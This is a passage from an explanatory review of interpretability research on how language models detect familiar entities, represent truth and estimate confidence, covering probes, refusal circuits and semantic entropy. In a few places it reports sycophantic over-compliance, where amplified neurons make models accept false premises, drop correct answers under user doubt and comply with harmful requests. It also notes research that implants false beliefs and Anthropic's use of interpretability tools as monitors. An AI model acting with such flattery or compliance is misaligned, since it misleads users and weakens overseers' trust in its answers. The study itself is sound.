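If a network processes "Barack Obama" and "Brenda Johnston" differently, something inside it should mark the difference. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a marker in *Do I Know This Entity?* A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Many of these vectors, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a mood.

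Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. One feature was active mainly on known entities of all four types, and it responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active mainly on unknown entities of all four types, and it responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

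These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about.

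Ferrando and colleagues also connected the features to the recall mechanism. Each attention step consists of many parallel units called heads. The heads that extract attributes attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less even to a known name. An unfamiliar name can therefore weaken the step that would otherwise supply a specific fact.

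The researchers found these features in the base model, which nobody had trained to refuse questions, but the features still controlled refusals in the chat model. It seems that pretraining produced a signal of familiarity and post-training connected it to refusing. Gopnik's argument overlooks this kind of by-product when it infers what a model can do from what developers reward.

However, this experiment counted an entity as known if the model got some facts about it right, and the model may still be wrong about others. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it was active where a writer reported that something was undisclosed or under investigation, so it may represent uncertainty in general.

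### A model that declines by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable copy of the network, with 30 million features, and traced which features activated or suppressed one another on a given prompt. Then they altered those features in the original model to check whether its answers changed as the copy predicted.

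When they used Claude simply to continue text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When they asked Claude, as an assistant, what sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of an athlete with that name.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer "Basketball". "Michael Batkin" does not activate the known-entity and known-answer features, so the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude named apparently random sports for Batkin, including chess.

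This mechanism can misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several known-entity and known-answer features, although the model apparently could not recall a paper of his. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined the Karpathy question too.

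The features therefore respond to whether the name is familiar, and the model answers as though it could also recall the requested fact. The wrong paper resembles an associated error, since Karpathy and the paper are both closely connected with deep learning. But Lindsey and colleagues did not measure this association the way Cheang's group did.

Their account of the circuit is incomplete. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. They had to alter the features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects. If the circuit were a simple default switch, activating the features for unknown names would be expected to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, but it did not.

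### When recognition comes without the facts

Other models also recognize names without having reliable facts about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models of different sizes on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before a model began its answer, a simple measure of how its neural activity was distributed separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The measure separated famous names from obscure real ones about equally well, so the models were not just reacting to odd spellings.

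The smallest model recognized the names about as well as the largest, but was much worse at recalling facts. Brzezinka asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes and counted an athlete only if all five answers were entirely correct. The count was 0 for the smallest model and 19 for the largest. A more lenient standard raised these numbers to 6 and 33. A typical mistake was to identify the athlete correctly but add an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Among the famous athletes, none of the internal measures consistently separated right answers from wrong ones.

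The models also hardly used their ability to recognize names when deciding whether to answer. In 2,520 responses about athletes, a third of which concerned invented people, they declined twice and hedged once.

Google's Gemma-4-12B uses an internal signal of how familiar a name is when it decides whether to answer, according to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026). The researchers shifted the model's hidden states along a direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar names. Shifting them one way made the model refuse every question about well-known people, and shifting them the other way made it answer every question about unknown or invented ones. Without intervention, it refused to answer about seven well-known people, most of whom registered as less familiar in its hidden states.

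A direction that separates real from invented names does not always have this effect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes one that detected invented entities perfectly but pushed the model away from refusing and toward making something up. Given the question "Capital of Norlandia?", the network was mostly preparing, at the layer with this direction, to repeat the start of the invented name. The direction was only a small part of the hidden state, and it lowered the scores of tokens that would begin a refusal.

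A model may also respond to the right signal but too weakly. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Just before each model began to write, the researchers compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin a refusal.

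The difference between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, the models still leaned toward answering. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the parts of the network that favor declining, which act in later layers than the parts that favor answering and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

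This is nearly the opposite of the circuit in Claude, where declining is the default and familiarity suppresses it. The models themselves may differ, since their developers trained them differently. The questions also differ, because a familiar name doesn't help a model recognize that a text lacks the answer.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

The experiments on names concern what happens before a model answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at activity while the model was answering. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Then they trained a classifier to distinguish the two from the activity of as few neurons as possible, where a neuron is a single unit in one of the feed-forward networks.

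The classifiers used fewer than one neuron in a thousand, and in some models about one in 100,000. They correctly classified 70 to 84 percent of answers to new trivia questions, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers that used equally many random neurons. They also worked on most models' answers about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. But on Llama-3.1-8B the classifier was right only 43 percent of the time, which was worse than the classifier that used random neurons.

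When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers. They also gave up correct answers more readily when a user expressed doubt and complied more often with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want. If so, the neurons predict errors because a compliant model answers questions it should decline, not because they represent falsehood.

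The classifiers also worked on the base models. Gao and colleagues attribute this to what next-token prediction rewards, much as Yiu and colleagues might. But the result counts against the claim that language models don't distinguish true from false, because pretraining produced neurons whose activity helps predict whether an answer is right.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the detection experiment on two small models from Google. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. They had less success identifying particular neurons as responsible. Of the 22 neurons the classifiers selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that were not selected. The selection changed when they resampled the training data, and none of the neurons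 selected for biomedical questions were also selected for search questions.

Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so part of this drop could reflect greater caution, but the result is no evidence that removing these neurons makes a model more accurate. Many neurons seem to carry information about upcoming errors, and the method picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily.

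### Right answers that lose at the last step

A network can also recall the right answer and still give a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined questions that Llama, Qwen and Mistral models got wrong. They tested whether the middle layers favored the first token of the correct answer over other answers of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. In a substantial share of the failures, the middle layers did favor the correct token, but a different token had the highest score at the end of the network.

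Ruscio and Thompson then raised the support for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successful answers. In most of the models, this ranked the correct token first in a majority of failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, so the network had not necessarily recalled the complete name and then failed to write it. Sometimes a model answered the same question correctly when the researchers changed only the format of the prompt. In those cases, copying internal activity from the successful run into the failed one increased the support for the correct token.

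A token may be more likely to win simply because it is common. This might explain why the chatbot in Marcus's example called Harry Shearer British, although nobody has looked inside that model to check. The network may also retrieve the correct answer as just one of several associations, as it did for Sukarno when it retrieved "Bangkok" as well as the correct "Jakarta". A researcher who knows the answer can pick it out, but the network may contain nothing that marks it as true.

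### Familiarity as evidence of truth

The claim that models recall facts and invent them by the same process is therefore wrong about many hallucinations and nearly right about others. When a model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, it samples tokens as usual but recalls little or nothing specific about that person. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives an example where this difference isn't visible in the output. A model predicted specific heights for both Mount Cook, which is real, and Mount Silverhorn, which is not, with almost equally concentrated probabilities. Inside the network, recall produced specific facts for real entities but only fragments of the name for fictional ones.

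When a model makes an associated error, by contrast, it goes through almost the same steps as when it recalls a fact. Other errors are somewhere in between, because the network begins to recall the right answer but something else outweighs the correct token at the end.

In these experiments, researchers can easily detect whether a subject is familiar to the network and whether the network is recalling something specific. Both correlate with truth, since people write more about famous subjects and models learn more about them. This is enough to refute the no-discrimination claim on the weakest reading of "discriminate". It does not amount to tracking truth, because the signal is weakest on false answers about familiar subjects, which are the cases that test for tracking. The scores of about 0.7 for separating right answers from wrong ones suggest that networks contain some signal beyond familiarity,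 but these experiments do not establish what it is.

Cheang's counts give a rough idea of how much detecting familiarity could reduce errors. Llama answered 71 percent of the questions wrongly. If a perfect detector had made it decline every question on which it made an unassociated error, 29 percent of its remaining answers would still have been wrong. For the most popular people, the detector would have reduced the error rate from 48 to about 21 percent.

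## Whether hidden states encode truth

Researchers look for a signal beyond familiarity by training probes on simple statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They run each statement through the model and record the hidden state at some layer, usually at the last word or the period, because only the end of a sentence has received information from all the earlier tokens. Then they train the probe to classify the statements as true or false from these hidden states, and test it on topics left out of its training.

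One of the simplest classifiers uses a difference of means. If μ_true is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ_false the average for the false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ_true − μ_false

A new statement with hidden state x gets the score

s = θ · (x − m)

where m is the average of all the training hidden states, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The probe classifies the statement as true if s is positive. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

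Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the average is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for an equal number of false ones. Then θ is (2, −1) and m is (2, 1.5). A new statement with the hidden state (2.5, 1) differs from m by (0.5, −0.5), so its score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5. The logistic function converts this score to about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

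Logistic regression, a more common method, adjusts the direction until it separates the training statements as well as possible. The result may differ from the direction in which truth changes the hidden state. Suppose that being true shifts a hidden state by (2, 0) and being long shifts it by (1, 1). Logistic regression might produce (1, −1), because length has no effect on a score computed with that direction. This direction is better for classifying statements, but moving a false statement's hidden state along it would not give the hidden state of a true one. The difference of means would be (2, 0) if the true and false statements are equally long on average, so this method is often better for researchers who want to alter hidden states as well as read them.

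### Early probes and the word "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to give each statement a probability p of being true while minimizing

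[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe for assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. The method sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so the researchers counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Some of the datasets contained questions about whether a review was positive or what an article was about, which are not quite questions about facts.

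When Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The model's hidden states seemed to encode the right answer even when its output was wrong. However, Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

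Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements labeled true or false on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to predict the labels from a language model's hidden states, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71 percent for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for Llama 2 7B. When they gave OPT a few labeled examples and had it judge the statements itself, it was right about 54 percent of the time.

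The probes were less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, scoring 56 to 64 percent depending on the layer. After the researchers adjusted the threshold for calling a sentence true, the best accuracy was about 71 percent. These sentences resemble real hallucinations more closely than statements assembled from tables do.

Azaria and Mitchell also explain how a model could contain a signal of falsehood and still write false sentences. The model writes one token at a time and doesn't revise earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible beginning, because people used to call Pluto the smallest planet, but there are few true ways to finish it. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A signal that appears only at the end of the sentence comes too late to prevent the error, although a program could still use it to delete the sentence.

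In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other topics classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. They then added the original facts and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

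A score well below 50 percent suggests that the probes had learned something specific, perhaps whether the main words in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together with or without "not", so such a probe would classify both the true statement and its false negation as true.

Contrast-consistent search was right 50 to 57 percent of the time. At two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". They gave sentences without a negation an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated sentences an average of at most 0.04. Since every pair contains exactly one negated sentence, these outputs nearly minimize the penalty without using any information about truth.

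### What a truth probe would have to show

More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would isolate truth. Researchers can train only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and these also tend to be easy to verify, widely believed and present in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do very well on them. Requiring logical consistency wouldn't rule out such a probe either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to 1.

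They also doubt that an accurate probe necessarily reveals what a model believes. Suppose a man forecasts stock prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he buys stocks according to his own bad forecasts. A probe could similarly extract accurate information that doesn't guide what the model does.

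Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions, proposed by Harding, for calling an internal pattern a representation of truth. The pattern has to carry information about truth, the model has to use that information, and the pattern has to be capable of being wrong. They argue that a system that only predicts tokens may still benefit from tracking the truth, so whether it does track the truth is mostly an empirical question. They don't conclude that language models lack beliefs.

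The early probes beat chance on new statements, which refutes the no-discrimination claim if it is only about correlation. To refute the claim on the readings that require tracking or use, a probe would have to pass harder tests:

- It should work on new topics, sentence forms and tasks, including negations.
- It should still work where truth comes apart from stand-ins such as likelihood, familiarity and common belief.
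- Shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction should change the model's answers as if the statement's truth had changed.

The condition that a representation can be wrong is easier to meet. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in a model, their probe mostly classified the claims as true. But this result is also a reason to doubt that such probes track truth independently of the claims in a corpus.

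### Separating truth from likelihood

In *The Geometry of Truth*, published three months after Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran experiments that came closer to passing these tests. They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. The datasets included negations and opposites.

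Negated statements separate truth from likelihood. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a sentence's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

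Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences were less likely than false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations. This rules out explanations specific to numbers but not likelihood, since the true translations were usually also the likely ones. The negated statements are a better test, and probes were more accurate on negated Spanish statements if their training data included negated statements about cities.

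Larger models also had a more general truth direction. In the smallest model, comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle one, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the largest, both kinds of comparison shared a direction. Within the middle model, early layers separated true from false in opposite directions for statements about cities and their negations, and later layers aligned the two. A probe's failure on negations can therefore depend on the model's size and the layer, as well as the training data.

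To find where the model stores this information, they ran it on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and copied its hidden states, one at a time, into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Copying the hidden states at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to label the Chicago statement TRUE. These hidden states seem to summarize the whole statement, not just its last word.

They then tested whether the model uses the truth direction. They showed it a few translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label, and shifted the hidden states at the end of the new translation. If D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

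(D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. For example, if D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, a shift that raises the latter to 0.45 has an effect of 0.85. These are the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Training text and method | False made true | True made false |
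|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations, contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction found with statements about cities almost reversed which statements about Spanish vocabulary the model labeled true and false. The methods classified these statements with about equal accuracy, but the difference of means had much larger effects on the model's labels, as the example with statement length would suggest.

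The direction from likely and unlikely text, shown in the last row, also had a strong effect, although it made a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the effect, but they suggest that the direction may have worked because true translations were also likely ones. The intervention therefore separates truth from likelihood less clearly than the classification tests do.

The prompt also explicitly asked for TRUE or FALSE. A model might compute a verdict when asked for one, but not compute it, or not use it, when a user asks where a botanist was born. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiment can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", as the paper acknowledges. Still, it is strong evidence that language models can separate true statements from false ones by something more than likelihood, and can use the difference.

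### Probes that work on only one kind of task

Marks and Tegmark used only short, declarative statements. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained to detect errors on one kind of task, such as recalling facts, also worked on similar tasks but not on very different ones. They concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness instead of one.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) proposed a geometric explanation. They ran the model on fifty questions of one kind, each followed by its right answer or a wrong one. They then subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers to get a direction for that kind of question. They did this for science exams, school biology and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

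In three of the five models, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was below 0.16, and it did not exceed 0.31 in any model. The science direction helped models choose answers to most of the other factual questions. But when models used it to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, their accuracy was 11 to 27 percentage points lower than when they used their own probabilities.

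The small cosines probably exaggerate how separate the directions are. Fifty examples give a noisy estimate in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, and noise pushes the cosine toward zero even if the underlying directions are the same. In one small Qwen model, the science direction improved the choice of biology answers by 20 points, although its cosine with the biology direction was small.

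Even within one kind of task, changing a statement's wording can affect how well a truth probe works. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on transformed versions of statements, using perplexity to measure how unusual each version is. It concludes that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance". A signal that depends on familiar wording can be informative about ordinary sentences and still fall well short of a person's knowledge that Denver is in the United States, which doesn't depend on how someone phrases it.

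A probe may also pick up the word a model is about to write. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) asked four models whether answers were correct and varied which reply meant "correct". When "No" meant correct, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48, about the same as guessing, while the larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.80. When the digit 0 meant correct, Llama scored 0.75 and Qwen 0.84. So Llama could judge the answers but could not reliably express its judgment when "No" meant correct.

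The researchers had also fitted a direction to the hidden states for the ordinary question, where "Yes" means correct. When they negated the question, this direction tended to lose the most accuracy where the model was best at switching its answer. The direction apparently reflected the model's upcoming "Yes" or "No" as well as its judgment of correctness.

Most probes also classify every statement as true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes. This matters for hallucination because a model that invents a birthplace for an unknown person may not represent whether the statement is true or false at all.

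### Whether hidden states hold more than the output

Many of these researchers hoped to show that models represent more about truth than their outputs reflect. *Correctness Is a Direction* argued this strongly. On answers to science questions, its direction separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. On TruthfulQA, the direction selected the right answer 72 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 29 to 40 percent for log-probability. Armstrong and colleagues inferred that models contain information about correctness that is lost before the output.

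The same paper is also listed under a much more cautious title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

One reason for caution is that the direction was compared with a weak baseline. The baseline scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens after the question, so the model never compared the options. With this method, Qwen-2.5-7B chose the right science answer 48 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the direction. But an answer can have a low probability because its wording is unusual, even if the model would pick it from a list. Models of this size generally do much better when they are given all the options and choose a letter.

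The direction's advantage was largest on TruthfulQA, which is a good test of whether the direction is independent of likelihood because the benchmark's questions make popular falsehoods likely. However, the benchmark's correct answers are often more guarded than its wrong ones, so fifty examples could be enough to find a direction that tracks cautious wording. Armstrong and colleagues describe the contrast as calibrated versus overconfident answers.

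The direction also failed to help with free-form answers. Using it to choose among five answers the model wrote to each trivia question gave 35.3 percent accuracy, slightly below the 36.0 percent the model achieved by always choosing the most probable token. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7 percent.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how a model can appear to conceal knowledge when it has only set its threshold badly. The researchers compared a probe, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and the answer it actually gave:

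| Model size | Probe | Gap between yes and no scores | Accuracy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.964 | 0.887 | 0.500 |
| 4 billion | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.923 |
| 8 billion | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.943 |

The smallest model answered "yes" every time, so its answers were useless. But its "yes" score was higher when "yes" was right, and raising the threshold for a "yes" would have recovered most of the information. In the larger models, the probe had almost no advantage left.

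If a model's output already separates right from wrong almost perfectly, the model discriminates very well, and a probe can improve only slightly on the output. A small advantage for probes therefore doesn't support Gopnik. It counts against the idea that models hide what they know, which is a different claim from the one Yiu and colleagues deny.

The results are more favorable to the Berkeley group when neither the hidden states nor the output contains much information about whether an answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes of hidden states with predictions based only on features of the prompt, such as the question's broad category. Using the hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 percentage points at most, and made them slightly worse for questions about obscure subjects. These differences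 were within the noise.

The same paper gives a good reason to expect this. The model determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its hidden states must contain whatever produces that behavior. Correctness also depends on the world, and a model can produce an answer without representing whether that answer is correct.

A probe can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), researchers fitted a direction to hidden states recorded after the question alone. Questions to which a model later replied "I don't know" scored at the low end of this direction, below those it attempted and got wrong. Some high-scoring wrong answers were near misses, such as a date off by one or a few years. The researchers accept that the direction could equally represent confidence. The score is the same whichever answer follows, so it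 can't distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question.

How much hidden states add to error detection depends on the task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds them to a detector that already uses output information. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, so a high score for the hidden states on that task is weak evidence that they encode truth.

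*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides better evidence for hidden knowledge. It uses models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to estimate economic statistics. A linear formula fitted to the hidden states using a few dozen known values was often more accurate than the model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. This held even for a model that reasons at length before answering.

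But the result fits the story of the uncle. The hidden state for a region might contain information about its industries and wealth, from which a fitted formula could estimate unemployment even if the model never did. The experiment establishes that the hidden state contains the information needed for the estimate, which may be enough for someone who wants the statistic.

Ruscio and Thompson found right answers in the middle layers of models that went on to give wrong ones, and tested whether the later layers used them. The right answer was readable in 23 to 43 percent of failures, depending on the model and the method of reading, while a control probe trained on shuffled labels flagged only 10 to 15 percent. Removing the direction for the correct answer from the middle layers weakened that answer's position at the output, but removing a random direction hardly did. The later layers therefore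 use this information even when the model gives a different answer.

But they warn against treating it as a belief. The three methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of them. The readable failures were also no easier to correct than the others.

Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text instead of fitting a direction. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in "Interpretability team priorities update", writes that this is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A translation such as "the model knows this is false" is easier to read than a score, but it needs the same tests as a probe, because the translator might have recognized the falsehood on its own or described a strange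 sentence as false.

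## Confidence, guessing and declining to answer

Chatbot users, who can't train a probe on the model, can decide whether to trust an answer by asking the model how sure it is, repeating the question and comparing the answers, or noticing that it sometimes declines to answer. These behaviors are also the best evidence of whether a model uses the signals that researchers find in its hidden states.

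### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's language models grade their own answers. The models are older than ChatGPT, but later researchers have used the method as a baseline. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States.
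2. The researchers put the question and the answer into a new prompt, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False".
3. They read off the probability that the model gives to "(A)" as its reply, which they call P(True).

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50 percent for most answers and poorly calibrated. With 20 graded examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. The answers that the largest model rated above 50 percent were then correct much more often than its answers overall, and this gap tended to grow with model size.

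This is harder than sorting textbook facts from random falsehoods, because a model's own wrong answers are plausible to it. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. They also did better when they were shown five of their own answers to a question before judging one of them, mainly when the answers were short.

Other results depended heavily on the question format. The largest models were well calibrated when they chose among lettered options, even on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. But when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. To choose it correctly, a model must reject every other option rather than just judge which is most likely. This failure fits Gopnik's view better than the other results.

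Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions separated the questions it could usually answer from the ones it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, the score was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school math problems and 0.606 on completing passages from stories. The predictions also rose when the prompt included a source that answered the question.

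A model could predict which questions it will answer correctly by judging how hard each question is for anyone. To test for this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions depended at least partly on which model was answering.

Training on human feedback made the model's probabilities look badly calibrated. Dividing its scores by 2.5 (β = 0.4) before converting them into probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. The training seems to have made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

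### Agreement across repeated answers

A witness who invents a story often changes the details when telling it again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, check a model's answers in a similar way:

1. They ask the model the same question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Another language model sorts the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France.
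3. They compute the entropy of the clusters, which is low when most of the answers mean the same thing.

If P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to question x falls in cluster c, the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

In the simplest version, P(c | x) is the share of sampled answers in cluster c. Suppose that, of ten answers about the botanist's birthplace, four are Warsaw, three Kraków, two Lviv and one Lublin. The semantic entropy is then about 1.28. If ten answers about Marie Curie all mean Warsaw, the entropy is zero.

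Grouping by meaning is essential. If the answers about Curie came in five wordings, each used twice, the entropy of the wordings would be ln 5 (about 1.61). A program that counted wordings would therefore rate the correct answer as more doubtful than the answers about the botanist.

Farquhar and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical, simple math and other questions. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790. P(True) scored 0.698, an entropy measure that ignored meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687. The classifier did even worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

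The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that are both false and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method does not detect misconceptions learned from training data, because the model repeats them every time and the semantic entropy stays low.

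A second model can sometimes expose such an error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5 percent of cases in which a model's own answers showed the least uncertainty. In those cases, models still disagreed significantly more when the answer was wrong. But models trained on much the same text will share many misconceptions, and comparing models reveals little about what any one of them can distinguish.

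Farquhar and colleagues take their results to mean that models are even better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath's group had argued, and add that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". A program outside the model collects the answers and computes the entropy. The model has no access to the other nine answers when it generates one. Its output probabilities contain information about its uncertainty, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model uses it.

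### Confidence in words

Chatbots can also state how confident they are. In Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, chatbots competed with people at predicting American football games during the 2023–24 season. Each week, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and about 50 people picked the winners and estimated how many of their picks would be right:

| | Correct picks | Estimated correct picks |
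|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% |

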